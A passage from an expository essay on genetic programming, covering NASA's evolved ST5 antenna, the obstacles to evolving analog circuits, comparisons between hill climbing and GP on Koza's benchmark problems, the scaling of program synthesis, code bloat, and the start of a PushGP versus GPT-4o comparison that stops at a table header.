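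Within a month of the change in orbit, the group had evolved and built a prototype of the new antenna. Hornby and colleagues attribute this speed to adjusting the fitness function. That was most of the work, but the search could succeed only because someone knew why four arms would fail and removed three of them. With evolutionary design, once the group had described the new problem, the computer could repeat the search and nobody had to work out a new shape by hand.

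Three copies of the evolved antenna flew between March 22 and June 30, 2006, one on each satellite. Each satellite also carried a conventional helix, the same mixed pair that had reached 80% on the mock-up. According to Hornby and colleagues, this design was the first computer-evolved antenna to be deployed and the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The flight is strong evidence that an evolved design can do a real job, but much weaker evidence about whether evolution was the best way to find it. The group wanted an antenna that met the requirements, and they did not compare their algorithms with each other or with any other search method. Two quite different representations gave nearly the same performance, which suggests that neither the trees nor the branches were essential. For the next project, an antenna element for a NASA communications satellite, the group combined an evolutionary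 algorithm with random hill climbing. They found one design that met the specifications for two separate types of element, and laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation.

That agreement between simulation and measurement made the method practical. In Microwave Journal's *JEM Engineering builds antenna for space*, Linden said that evolved antennas look haphazard but "have nearly always worked as predicted by simulation" the first time anyone built them. He had reason to be positive, as chief scientist of the company that made them, but the ST5 tests are consistent with his claim. A failed prototype would also have cost little, since the antenna was a few pieces of bent wire.

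### Why chip designers kept to circuits they knew

Trent McConaghy and Georges Gielen of the Catholic University of Leuven had helped bring software for analog circuit design into industrial use. In 2005 they reported in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* that GP was "not in use at all for topology design in industry". A circuit's topology is its set of components and the connections between them. Software that chose the sizes of the components was already on sale, but a person had to supply the topology first. McConaghy and Gielen admired Koza's patented circuits as an achievement in AI, but added that engineers in the field would be very surprised to hear anyone describe automated analog design as a success.

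Their explanation starts with the steps that follow the netlist, which was the final output of Koza's runs. Someone has to convert the netlist into a layout, a pattern of overlapping shapes that represent components and wires. The manufacturer makes masks from the layout and uses them to produce the chips. The masks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If the finished chip does not work, the company has to revise the design and pay for new masks, and the delay in reaching the market can cost even more. An unfamiliar topology makes such a failure more likely.

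A circuit can meet its specification in an ordinary simulation and still fail on a chip. The temperature, supply voltage and load all vary in use. Layout introduces unwanted effects, as when the material between two wires behaves like a capacitor that is not in the netlist. Because manufacturing is imprecise, component values can also differ by 10 to 20% from one chip or production run to another.

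Experienced designers build protection against this variation into the topology. Two neighboring components on the same chip usually differ from each other by only 1 or 2%, so a designer makes performance depend on the ratio between them instead of on either value alone. If both come out 15% too high, the ratio hardly changes. For similar reasons, designers copy one accurate reference current around the chip instead of generating several, and arrange circuits in matched halves that respond to the difference between two voltages. In a simulation that gives every component exactly its intended value, a circuit without these precautions can score just as well. Selection then does not favor the robust circuit, and may favor the fragile one if it does slightly better under ideal conditions.

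The simulator also has errors. SPICE describes a transistor with a model that may have hundreds of parameters, and such models are unreliable in some conditions, for instance where a transistor passes from one mode of operation to another. Designers know about these weak spots and avoid them. An evolutionary search tends to move toward them, because a bad circuit that looks excellent through a model error gets a high score and leaves more descendants. McConaghy and Gielen call such results "cheats". One example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors, which scores well in simulation but is useless in practice. The remedy is to add a rule about the ratio of width to length and run the search again. Each rule takes time because someone has to notice the problem, and a search over whole topologies has far more room for such mistakes than one that only adjusts sizes.

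This makes the designers' preference for familiar circuits more reasonable. Experts have analyzed a known topology, and factories have produced it through many generations of chip technology, so its record reflects effects that the simulator models badly or omits. Designers usually create new topologies by varying old ones, because most of the evidence then still applies. The only evidence for an evolved circuit is the simulation, and the search favors circuits that perform better in simulation than they would in reality.

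### The 152-year estimate

The fitness evaluation could include the missing effects, as the antenna group's did with random changes to angles and wires. McConaghy and Gielen estimated how much computing time this would take for a circuit. They assumed eight combinations of operating conditions, ten random samples of manufacturing variation for each, and one minute to run all the tests on one sample with a one-gigahertz processor. Including layout effects would make each simulation about ten times slower. They took 100 million designs as typical of a GP run on a more challenging problem, and assumed 1,000 machines working in parallel.

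8 × 10 × 1 minute × 10 = 800 minutes per design

800 minutes × 100,000,000 designs ÷ 1,000 machines = 80,000,000 minutes, or about 152 years

Without the checks across operating conditions, manufacturing samples and layout effects, the same run would take about 69 days. Koza's group had already done a run of almost 29 days on a thousand slower processors, so a search of that length was conceivable. Nearly all of the 152 years comes from those checks, which multiply the computation by 800 to test whether a circuit would still work once manufactured and in use.

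McConaghy and Gielen thought some of their assumptions were optimistic. Ten samples are few for an accurate model of manufacturing variation, which has eight random variables per transistor and hundreds for a medium-sized circuit. They also expected tougher problems to need simulations 6 to 600 times as long and 10 to 100 times as many designs, which together would raise the estimate to between 9,000 and 9 million years.

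In another respect the estimate is too high, because it assumes that every candidate gets the full set of tests. Most circuits in a GP run are poor, and one quick simulation is enough to reject many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in a hundred needed the full 800 minutes and the rest needed one minute each. The average would fall to about nine minutes, and the run would take less than two years, though a real search would risk discarding some robust designs. McConaghy and Gielen judged that the existing GP techniques for handling variation required too much computation to be used for refining designs. But they regarded speed as a problem of "algorithm engineering" and listed many possible ways to increase it, including better building blocks, faster estimates of performance and the reuse of information from earlier runs.

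### Why faster computers might not be enough

If the problem had stayed the same, ordinary hardware progress would have made the brute-force run practical. Cutting 152 years to one month requires a computer about 1,800 times as fast. If capacity doubles every 18 months, as Koza assumed, that speedup takes roughly 16 years, from 2005 to 2021.

McConaghy and Gielen argued that analog circuit design would get harder as computers got faster. Koza had described GP as "Mooreware", a method that improves with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They called analog circuit design "Anti-Mooreware" because the smaller transistors that speed up computers are also harder to model. For example, designers increasingly had to account for electrical noise that spreads through the silicon beneath the circuit. One simulation of this noise took 30 minutes on four processors,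 or 120 times the computing time of the one-minute simulation in the original estimate. At Koza's assumed rate, hardware would need about ten years to make up for this effect alone.

Smaller transistors also make some established topologies unusable. Supply voltages fall with each generation of chips, but the voltage needed to switch a transistor on cannot fall as quickly. Eventually there is too little voltage left to stack one transistor on top of another, a common arrangement called a cascode. The alternatives use more power, run more slowly or risk becoming unstable. The need for new topologies might favor GP, but a search also has to satisfy tighter constraints, and designers have less past experience to check its results against.

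The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but not its size. McConaghy and Gielen gave one example of a simulation that needed more computing, and did not measure whether the computing needed for modeling rises as fast as computing power over several generations. The difficulty is also greatest for chips that use the newest technology. Even so, their point weakens version (a) of the compute thesis in this field, because by the time engineers had enough computing to solve the circuit problem of 2005, they would have been trying to solve a harder one.

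### Giving the search what engineers know

Koza's group had recognized much of this before the 152-year estimate appeared. They had deliberately withheld engineering knowledge from their earlier runs, but they concluded that GP, like a practicing engineer, did not have to begin each job from first principles. Koza, Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Towards Industrial Strength Automated Design of Analog Electrical Circuits*, reported on a continuing project to design an amplifier. They scored each candidate on 16 measures, using five simulated test setups. They also described five ways to use knowledge that applies to all analog circuits and two ways to use knowledge about the particular problem.

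McConaghy and Gielen credited this project with testing circuits under different operating conditions and using test setups from a commercial supplier of design software, but they considered its treatment of manufacturing variation very rough. Koza's group had also tried evolving a circuit and its layout together. That made the run about 30 times slower, even though the group drastically simplified the layout problem and left the layout's unwanted electrical effects out of the simulation. A 16-part fitness measure is far closer to a real specification than the single score for the Campbell filter, but the work was still only a step toward an industrial method.

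In 2007 McConaghy, Gielen and two colleagues took the use of existing knowledge much further. Koza's instructions could insert almost any component almost anywhere, so most of the circuits they could describe were useless. The new method searched for ways to combine and size circuit blocks that engineers already trusted. *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) describes a later form of it called MOJITO. Experts specify the blocks and organize them in a hierarchy, so that a large block offers a choice of smaller ones to fill its parts. The search cannot rewire a block at random, so every design it returns is a combination of familiar pieces. The group calls these designs "trustworthy by construction".

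This removed a huge number of circuits from the search, including nearly all of those that could exploit an error in SPICE by connecting transistors in ways no engineer would. The group reported that reuse cut the computing needed by orders of magnitude. At the rate of hardware improvement Koza assumed, each tenfold saving equals about five years of progress. A thousandfold saving would reduce 152 years to about eight weeks on the same machines.

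If experts choose the blocks and how they can fit together, a search may find an excellent new combination, but it cannot discover a new kind of block. The 2007 method partly addressed this limit by allowing some new structure and letting designers trade trust against performance. They could see what each departure from known circuits would gain and decide whether it was worth the risk. Engineers already worked in much the same way, preferring to change a proven topology a little at a time.

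The method also makes it harder to credit the success to evolution alone. Koza's group had left circuit theory to the simulator, but the Leuven group built decades of circuit design knowledge into the representation itself. This knowledge, more than a faster processor, made the search practical. That fits Sutton's observation that researchers build in human knowledge to get results sooner. His warning about the long run applies less clearly here, because the knowledge also gave designers good reason to trust the result, which more searching could not do.

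### Formulas that describe circuits

McConaghy and Gielen had more immediate success when they used GP to describe circuits instead of inventing them. An engineer can improve an amplifier with the help of a formula that relates its performance to the voltages and currents inside it. People had traditionally derived such formulas by hand. McConaghy and Gielen generated data with SPICE and used GP to fit formulas to the data (symbolic regression), with some changes to GP to keep the formulas readable.

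For one amplifier they obtained formulas for six measures of performance, all with errors below 10% on both the data used for fitting and separate test data. The formula for phase margin, which indicates how far an amplifier is from breaking into unwanted oscillation, was

phase margin = 90.5 + 190.6 × (id1 ÷ vsg1) + 22.2 × (id2 ÷ vds2)

where id1 and id2 are currents through particular transistors and vsg1 and vds2 are voltages across them. A designer can see at once which quantities matter and in which direction. In a comparison on six modeling problems, GP also predicted more accurately than nine popular methods that did not produce readable formulas. The comparison was McConaghy and Gielen's own, but it tested GP against real alternatives, which the antenna project did not.

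This task avoids several of the obstacles to circuit design. SPICE produces the data once, and the computer can then score each formula against it without a new simulation. Nobody has to manufacture the formula, and an engineer can read it, compare it with what is known about the circuit and check it against further simulations before relying on it. An undetected mistake may waste time but does not by itself ruin a set of masks.

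They also used GP to find equations for how a circuit changes over time, so that engineers could simulate a large system without calculating every transistor. Building such a model by hand for one type of circuit could take a student an entire doctorate. For a latch, a circuit that stores one bit, GP produced a series of models of increasing complexity. The simplest had two short equations and an error of 15.1% on the data used to fit it, while the most accurate of those they listed had three equations and an error of 3.3%. An engineer could choose among them based on the accuracy the larger simulation needed.

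## Genetic programming against hill climbing on Koza's own test problems

A simpler search might do as well as genetic programming (GP) given the same number of fitness evaluations. The antenna group did not test this. In his 1992 book, Koza compared GP with generating programs at random, but that is a weak test because random generation does not use earlier scores.

Hill climbing is a tougher baseline. It keeps one candidate, changes it at random, and keeps the change if the score does not fall. It therefore has selection and mutation, but no population or crossover. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried it on problems that Koza had used to demonstrate GP.

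### The 11-multiplexer

A multiplexer is a circuit that selects one of several data lines. The 11-multiplexer has three address inputs (a0, a1 and a2) and eight data inputs (d0 to d7), each of which is 0 or 1. The address inputs encode a number from 0 to 7,

m = a0 + 2 × a1 + 4 × a2,

and the correct output is the value of data input number m. If a1 is 1 and the other two address inputs are 0, for example, the output has to equal d2. Koza's GP built programs from the eleven inputs and the functions AND, OR, NOT and IF. A program's score was the number of correct outputs over all 2,048 combinations of inputs.

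There are 2^2048 different functions of eleven such inputs, or about 10^616, so nobody could expect to find the right one by chance. But the score gives a search a lot of guidance. A program that always outputs d0 is right in all 256 cases where the address is 0 and in half of the others, for a score of 1,152. The program (IF a2 d4 d0), which outputs d4 when a2 is 1 and d0 otherwise, is always right for two addresses and scores 1,280. Each further address adds 128 points, so a search can solve the problem one address at a time.

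Juels and Wattenberg (1995), in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, compared Koza's published results with a hill climber that worked on the same kind of program. The hill climber started from a program consisting of a single input. At each step, it picked a random point in the program and replaced the function or input there with another. If a new function needed a different number of arguments from the old one, it added random inputs or deleted arguments at random to match.

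Over 100 runs, the hill climber needed an average of 19,235 evaluations to find a correct program. Koza had reported an average of 46,667 over 21 runs. For success rates, Juels and Wattenberg used a different set of 54 runs by Koza, with a population of 4,000.

| Evaluations | GP runs that had succeeded | Hill-climbing runs that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | not reported | 61% |
| 40,000 | 28% | 98% |
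| 60,000 | 78% | 99% |
| 80,000 | 90% | 100% |

Koza's average and percentages come from two sets of runs with slightly different selection schemes, but hill climbing did much better than both sets. Its programs contained 88 functions and inputs on average, while a person can write a correct program with 22.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because it depends on the settings. Koza's GP used no mutation, and a population of 4,000 uses 4,000 evaluations before any selection. The fastest hill-climbing run finished after 3,733. A smaller population might have narrowed the gap. Daida, Ampy and colleagues (1999), in *Challenges with Verification, Repeatability, and Meaningful Comparison in Genetic Programming*, showed that loopholes in common research and reporting practices can produce gains of up to a hundredfold with no substantive change to GP, whereas the two averages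 here differ by a factor of 2.4.

Counting evaluations also leaves out elapsed time, which matters on a parallel computer. Ninety percent of Koza's runs succeeded within 20 generations. With 1,000 processors, scoring a generation of 4,000 programs would take about as long as four evaluations, so 20 generations would take about as long as 80. A hill climber needs the result of each change before making the next, and even the fastest of the hundred hill-climbing runs took 3,733 steps, so GP could have finished first despite using more evaluations in total. Hill climbing can also use extra processors, for example by testing many changes at once, but GP needed no modification to use a machine like Koza's.

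### Why the hill climber did not get stuck

Hill climbing can get stuck on a flawed candidate that every available change makes worse. Juels and Wattenberg suggest that their method succeeded partly because this search space has no such candidates, which they call "strict local minima", and they add that the same is true for any Boolean formula.

A hill climber that accepts equal scores can always keep moving, because every program has at least one permitted change that leaves its score the same. Every program contains at least one input, say d3. One kind of permitted change replaces that input with an AND of two random inputs, which may both be d3. Since (AND d3 d3) always equals d3, the new program has the same score as the old one.

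However, a harmless change may not lead to a better program. Suppose the task were to decide whether an even number of the eleven inputs are 1. Any program whose output does not depend on all eleven would get exactly 1,024 of the 2,048 cases right, so the score could not rise until the output depended on every input. This problem has no strict local minima either, but a hill climber would have very little to guide it. The multiplexer is much easier because partial solutions raise the score.

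### Lang's random partners

Juels and Wattenberg's hill climber had neither a population nor crossover, so their result doesn't show whether crossover was useful. Kevin Lang tested this more directly in *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem* (1995). GP's crossover makes a large change to a program by inserting a subtree from another program that selection has favored. Lang instead crossed the best program found so far with random programs, so the changes were still large but the new material had not been selected. He used a problem from chapter 9 of Koza's book, where Koza had shown that GP was more efficient than random generation, and found that his method was more efficient than GP.

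Lang suggested that, for this task, fragments of good programs might have no special value when moved into other programs. In that case, crossover would be only a large mutation, and GP would gain nothing by keeping a population to supply them.

Koza disputed the paper in a 24-page reply, *A Response to the ML-95 paper entitled "Hill climbing beats genetic search"*, which he distributed on July 11, 1995, at the machine learning conference in Tahoe City, California.

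Lang's result is a weak basis for generalizing, because it concerns one small problem and Lang limited his own suggestion to that task. He also made two changes at once, replacing the population with a single best program and the selected partners with random ones, so either could account for the improvement. Keeping Koza's population and randomizing only the partners would have separated their effects. But chapter 9's case for GP still fails, because random generation was too weak a baseline to show that GP needed its population, and Lang beat GP on the same problem without one.

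### The artificial ant

Hill climbing might simply suit Boolean problems. Koza's book also included a different kind of problem, the artificial ant, on which neither method does well. *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (Wilson and Kaur, 2013) describes the usual version. A simulated ant starts in the corner of a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges join, and has to collect 89 pieces of food along a winding trail with 55 empty squares. Its program can move it forward, turn it left or right, and check for food directly ahead. The computer repeats the program until the ant has collected all the food or made 600 moves and turns.

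In 1998, Langdon and Poli found that several versions of GP, hill climbing and simulated annealing (which is like hill climbing but sometimes accepts a worse candidate) did little better than random search on the ant problem. One reason is that good programs often score badly after a small change. Because the program repeats, one altered turn can recur dozens of times and take the ant far from the trail.

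Langdon and Poli also found that the scores are misleading. To build the simplest solutions, a search has to assemble large pieces before they score above average. In some cases, it cannot build a solution from small pieces that each score above average. Selection then doesn't help in the early stages, because it discards the pieces that a solution needs.

In a follow-up, Langdon and Poli (1998) changed the task so that the ant had to follow the trail in roughly the right order and find food quickly. A simple GP system then performed about three times better. At the rate of hardware progress that Koza assumed, a threefold gain in computing power takes a little over two years.

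Wilson and Kaur made further progress by studying what the programs do. They generated 90,000 random programs and found that average scores rose with the number of different squares the ant visited. Most of the grid is empty, so an ant's path depends largely on its sequence of moves and turns when no food is nearby. Long sequences produce something close to a random walk. Most short sequences take the ant around the same few squares, but most high-scoring programs also use short sequences, which happen to avoid such loops. Wilson and Kaur used these findings to design a new form of crossover and a new set of functions, and both compared well with published results on this trail and on a harder one. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the representation and the method of variation, which people could improve once they understood the problem.

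### The case for recombination

Holland's building-block hypothesis gives a reason to expect more from crossover. Under this hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works well when short patterns that raise the score can combine into longer patterns that raise it further. Different candidates in a population can discover different patterns at the same time, and crossover can combine them in one candidate.

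Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1993), in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, compared the two methods on a problem designed to suit the genetic algorithm, which they called a "Royal Road". A candidate is a string of 64 zeros and ones, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block made up entirely of ones adds 8 to the score, and a block with even one zero adds nothing. They expected the genetic algorithm to do well and simple hill climbing to do poorly, since a hill climber has to get all eight bits of a block right before its score improves.

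The genetic algorithm took 61,334 evaluations on average, while a hill climber that changed one random bit at a time took 6,179. Two other kinds of hill climber never succeeded within 256,000 evaluations. The successful one accepted changes that left the score the same, so it could keep changing bits until it happened to complete a block.

Mitchell and colleagues attributed the genetic algorithm's slowness partly to "hitchhiking". When one string completes a block, its high score gives it many descendants, which inherit both the block and the wrong bits elsewhere in the string. These wrong bits spread through the population and reduce the variety that crossover needs to complete the other blocks.

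To find out how fast recombination could be in principle, they analyzed an idealized genetic algorithm. It generates a completely new random string at each step, recognizes any finished block, and immediately copies that block into a saved string. For N blocks of eight bits, the expected numbers of evaluations are approximately

hill climbing: 301 × N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

idealized genetic algorithm: 256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

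With eight blocks, these come to about 6,550 and 700. The hill climber slows down as it completes blocks, because more of its changes fall inside finished ones. When only one block is left, seven out of eight changes are useless. A new random string tests every unfinished block at once, with a 1 in 256 chance of completing each. Recombination's advantage grows in proportion to N, so on this analysis it helps more on problems with more independent parts.

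Nobody could use the idealized version, because it requires knowing in advance which blocks are correct. A real genetic algorithm can use only the total score, and the conditions for approaching the ideal conflict. Selection has to be strong enough to preserve finished blocks but weak enough to limit hitchhiking. Mutation has to maintain variety, but it also damages finished blocks.

Mitchell and colleagues got closer to this balance on a 128-bit problem where the score rose only slightly as larger groups of blocks came together. In results they called preliminary, a real genetic algorithm did better than hill climbing. It assembled groups of two and four blocks much faster and reached groups of four about twice as often, though neither method assembled a group of eight within a million evaluations.

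Juels and Wattenberg found another such case in scheduling, where the goal is to finish a set of jobs on shared machines as early as possible. Their hill climber first did at least as well as a published genetic algorithm. They then built a new genetic algorithm that used the hill climber's representation of a schedule and a different crossover. They ran the new algorithm and the hill climber 100 times each, with 150,000 evaluations per run. On one standard problem, schedules averaged 956 in length for the new algorithm and 966 for hill climbing. On another, they averaged 1,193 and 1,205. The published algorithm had averaged 977 and 1,215. Changing the genetic algorithm's representation and crossover together shortened schedules more than switching from hill climbing to the new algorithm did.

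These successes all used fixed-length strings, which have an advantage over GP's trees. A block of eight ones is equally useful in any string if it stays in the same position, whereas a subtree's value can depend on the program around it. In the multiplexer, (IF a0 d1 d0) is correct for addresses 0 and 1, but crossover may move it to a branch that handles addresses 6 and 7, where it is no better than a guess. This may be one reason GP's population helped so little on Boolean problems.

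### From small problems to circuits

The multiplexer and Lang's problem show that success with GP doesn't prove that breeding was necessary, but they don't show that hill climbing would have matched GP on Koza's circuits. Circuits have more parts, which might favor recombination for the reason Mitchell and colleagues give. The Campbell filter is also a ladder of similar rungs. Crossover can copy a working rung in one step, while a hill climber that changes one component at a time would have to build each rung again. But the right size for a component depends on the other components, so a rung that works in one circuit may make another worse.

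Small problems are useful because researchers can run each method a hundred times and separate a real difference from luck. Koza's group usually had only one or two runs of each circuit problem, but it could still have made a useful comparison. One filter run had simulated about 21 million circuits by the time it produced the seven-rung ladder. With the same number of simulations, 64 hill climbers, one for each of the Parsytec's processors, could each have tried about 330,000 circuits. If one of them had also found a ladder, the success would have been due mostly to the building instructions, the simulator and the number of simulations, which both methods can use. If all 64 had failed, Koza would have had direct evidence that breeding helped on a problem engineers cared about. Researchers can run the same kind of equal-budget test on recent systems in which a language model proposes the changes.

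## Evolving general-purpose programs from examples

Koza's claim for GP went well beyond circuits and formulas. If virtually every problem in AI is a search for a computer program, a method that finds programs ought to write ordinary software, given only examples of what the software should do. Researchers call this task program synthesis. GP has evolved sorting routines and many other short programs this way, but nobody has used it to evolve an operating system or a database, as Stimpson (2018) points out in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*. Computers have become much faster since Koza's 1992 book, yet evolved programs are still short, mainly because of how quickly the computation needed for the search grows with the length of the program.

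### Changes that help only together

In a simple language, a loop that repeats an action for every item in a list may need one statement to set a counter, one to increase it, one to test whether it has reached the end of the list, and one to jump back. A program with only three of these statements usually performs the action once or never stops, rather than doing three quarters of the job.

To see what this does to a search, take a program with k wrong statements. Each place could hold any of ten statements, only one of which is right. If the score rises only when all k are right, a random choice for all the places succeeds with probability (1/10)^k, so the search needs about 10^k trials on average. If every correct statement raises the score by itself, the search can keep each one as it finds it. Changing one random place at a time then takes an average of

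10 × k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) trials.

| Statements to correct (k) | Trials if each one raises the score | Trials if only the full set does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 114 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 293 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 720 | 10^20 |

Koza's hardware grew by a factor of 13,900. If the number of trials grew by the same factor, a search that could previously correct ten statements could correct more than 36,000 in the first case and about 14 in the second.

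Most programming tasks fall somewhere between these extremes, and the person who writes the fitness function can move a task toward the easier one. In *AI Programmer*, Becker and Gottschlich (2017) evolved programs in a language of only eight instructions. Their search took 580,900 generations to find a program that printed "hello world". The fitness function guided the search steadily by scoring each character on how close it came to the right one, which was possible only because the function already contained the answer. To evolve a program that printed a different text depending on whether the user typed 1, 2 or 3, they added a bonus for using more memory cells and a penalty for reusing the same print instruction, so they had to know something about how a solution would work.

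### Measuring the cost

In experiments he first published in 2011, Stimpson measured how quickly the computation needed rises. His first task was to sort a list of numbers. Each run kept 20 programs, scored them by how nearly they sorted three lists, and bred the next generation from the best four. He repeated the task with three sets of program statements, and also generated programs at random to find out what share could sort.

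| Statements available | Shortest sorting program he could write | Random programs that sort | Median generations to evolve one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete loop; "compare two items and swap if needed" | 3 statements | 1 in 760 | 242 |
| Parts of a loop; "compare and swap" | 11 statements | 1 in 390,000 | 30,101 |
| Parts of a loop; separate "compare" and "swap" | 12 statements | 1 in 31 million | 34,934 |

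These figures are for programs with two variables. The task is the same in every row, but writing it in the lowest-level statements takes four times as many statements and 144 times as many generations. The second row took nearly as many generations as the third, even though working programs were far more common. Stimpson tentatively explains this anomaly by noting that a loop took five statements to build, while a single "compare and swap" improved the score immediately. A mutation could therefore break a nearly finished loop and still raise the score.

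Stimpson then added variables, which made working programs rarer, and found an approximate rule:

G ≈ K ÷ √D

G is the median number of generations, D is the share of all possible programs that work, and K is roughly constant for a given set of statements. With the first set, going from two variables to twenty made working programs about 620 times rarer and evolution about 44 times slower. The rule predicts a somewhat smaller slowdown of about 25 times, the square root of 620.

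His figures also allow a comparison with generating programs at random, which typically takes about 0.7 ÷ D attempts to find a solution. On the easiest version of the task, GP evaluated about 4,800 programs, nine times the roughly 530 that random generation would have needed. On the hardest, it evaluated about 700,000, one-thirtieth of the 21 million that random generation would have needed. GP therefore performed better relative to random generation as solutions became rarer.

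However, the square root of an exponential still grows exponentially. Stimpson illustrated this with an imaginary language of ten statements, assuming that the number of working programs grows as the square root of the number of possible ones. A program of 20 statements would take about 10^5 generations, one of 40 would take 10^10, one of 80 would take 10^20 and one of 160 would take 10^40. Every four additional statements multiply the number of generations by ten. He considered the last case hopeless on any hardware, though a competent programmer could write 160 statements in a day or two.

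The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. Stimpson established the rule by changing the number of variables, and it did not hold when he changed only the length of the programs. His populations of 20 were also far below the 500 that Poli and colleagues recommend. But with the second set of statements, raising the population from 20 to 1,280 cut the median number of generations only sixfold, so the number of programs evaluated rose about elevenfold. A second system evolved tree-shaped programs for the parity problem, with a population of 1,000 and optional subroutines. It roughly followed the rule, but only over a narrow range of difficulty. Subroutines reduced the median for five inputs only from 36 generations to 32.

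GP did much better when a candidate was a set of numbers to tune. In one test, all ten numbers had to be close to zero, and the score rose smoothly as any of them approached zero. Only about one candidate in four trillion was good enough, yet the median run took 1,983 generations, compared with the roughly 20 million predicted by the rule from the sorting task. Each number could improve independently, so this problem belongs with the easier case in the first table.

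The opposite extreme can make a search fail even when there are very few candidates. Stimpson built a problem in which each candidate was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 6. Two of the 49 possible pairs were correct, and trying every pair would have taken 49 evaluations. But a mutation could change only one number, and changing either number alone in a second-best pair lowered the score. About a third of runs got stuck on those pairs, including one that he stopped after 100 million generations.

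### Trying several edits at once

A search can get past this kind of obstacle by making several changes before checking the score. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2022) kept one current program and searched for short lists of edits that improved it. When it found none, it replaced a random part of the program and continued from there.

They tested the new method on 200 list-manipulation tasks. They generated each task from a hidden program whose tree had 10 to 15 nodes, larger than in earlier studies, and gave every method an hour per task. GP solved 65 tasks, simulated annealing 62, hill climbing 80 and the new method 141. On 185 text-transformation tasks, GP solved 159, hill climbing 156 and the new method 172.

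These totals are about equal for GP and hill climbing, but the two methods differed on the harder tasks. Yuan and Banzhaf ran each method 50 times on ten hard text tasks. GP succeeded in 334 of its 500 runs, hill climbing in 58 and the new method in 485. This hill climber rejected changes that left the score the same and restarted from scratch when stuck, whereas the one that beat GP on the multiplexer accepted equal scores, so the result may not hold for every hill climber. The comparison does show that the form of the search can matter a great deal when computing time is equal. But the new method still left 59 of the 200 list tasks unsolved after an hour each, although each had a solution of at most 15 nodes.

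### Bloat and lost changes

Long programs also make evolution less effective. The usual explanation for bloat, the growth of programs without any gain in score, is that useless code protects programs from damage. When most of a program does nothing, crossover will probably change a part that does not matter, so the child works as well as its parent. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) notes that the same code also makes a program harder to improve.

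William Langdon, who had studied the artificial ant with Poli, investigated where this leads in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017). He ran GP for up to 100,000 generations on the 6-multiplexer, a smaller version of the 11-multiplexer. Some programs grew to more than 100 million nodes. In one run that he stopped at a million nodes, an average of only about 497 instructions affected the output.

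The working code sat near the root of the tree, where the program produces its final answer, and was surrounded by subtrees whose output never changed. For example, combining an input with its own opposite through AND always gives 0. Most changes to the inputs of such a subtree leave its output at 0, and the code beneath it has no effect on the program's answer. In a typical run, once every program in the population was correct, 99.6% of new children differed from their parents only in code below such a constant. In a population of 500, about two children per generation had a change anywhere else.

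Since these programs were already perfect, the experiment shows how well bloat protects a solution but not how much it slows the search for one. Langdon's later work suggests that bloat does slow the search, because most operations lose information, which is a problem for deep programs generally. An AND of two inputs is 1 in only a quarter of cases, so over the 64 tests of the 6-multiplexer its output carries about 52 bits of information, while each input carries 64. When a change is made deep in a tree, any operation between it and the root may cancel its effect.

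In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) inserted a random value into evolved programs as they ran, almost ten million times. Only disruptions near the root affected the answer. The effect shrank exponentially with depth d, at a rate between e^(−d/3) and e^(−d/5), so at a depth of 30 between one part in 22,000 and one part in 400 of the effect remains. Adding test cases does not fully solve the problem. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon found that deep changes to large random formulas seldom affected the score, even with 1,501 tests. Selection cannot favor a change that has no effect on the score, so much of the computing used on very deep programs is wasted.

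Improvement does not stop completely in very long runs. Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas to fit a polynomial for up to a million generations, at speeds equivalent to 1.1 trillion program operations a second. Some programs exceeded two billion instructions. Innovation continued, but they concluded that the programs' depth limited it and argued for a more open structure instead of deep nesting. Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that were sequences of instructions instead of trees. He typically found hundreds of improvements late in runs of 100,000 generations, although the long programs again withstood most crossovers and mutations.

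A user can limit the size of programs, but Yuan and Banzhaf say that methods of controlling growth have usually given unsatisfactory results or made performance worse. A limit also doesn't help with a task that needs a long program.

### PushGP and GPT-4o on the same tasks

The two standard sets of tasks for program synthesis with GP are PSB1 and PSB2 (Program Synthesis Benchmark). Helmuth and Spector published the 29 tasks of PSB1 in 2015. Across 54 later papers, one GP system or another solved all but three of them. In 2021, Helmuth and Kelly published PSB2, a set of 25 harder tasks from coding websites and university homework. One task, Middle Character, is to return the middle character of a piece of text, or the middle two if its length is even. Another, Spin Words, is to reverse every word of five or more letters. Each task has a written description and a million example inputs with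 their correct outputs, plus a few examples of unusual cases.

In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) used PSB2 to compare OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o with PushGP, a GP system that evolves sequences of instructions in a language called Push. Each PushGP run had 1,000 programs per generation and up to 1,200 generations, or up to 1.2 million candidates.

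Unlike Koza's GP, PushGP chooses parents by their results on individual examples instead of by a total score. This method, called lexicase selection, lets a program that handles a few difficult cases survive even if it does badly on the rest. In a 2022 study by Helmuth and Spector, it solved 13 of the 25 tasks. A version that tests each generation on only some of the examples, and so can run more generations, solved 17. Hernandez and colleagues used the second version. They also left out crossover, which Koza considered central, and used only a mutation that adds and deletes instructions. These settings had worked best for these tasks in earlier tests.

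PushGP received only examples. GPT-4o received the same examples, the written description, or both. When GPT-4o received only examples, the function it had to complete had a meaningless name that gave no hint about the task. Each method had 100 attempts at each task. An attempt succeeded if the program passed all the examples provided and 2,000 others.

| Method and input | Tasks solved at least once, 200 examples | Tasks solved in at least half of attempts, 200 examples | Tasks solved at least once, 50 examples |
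|---|---|---|---|
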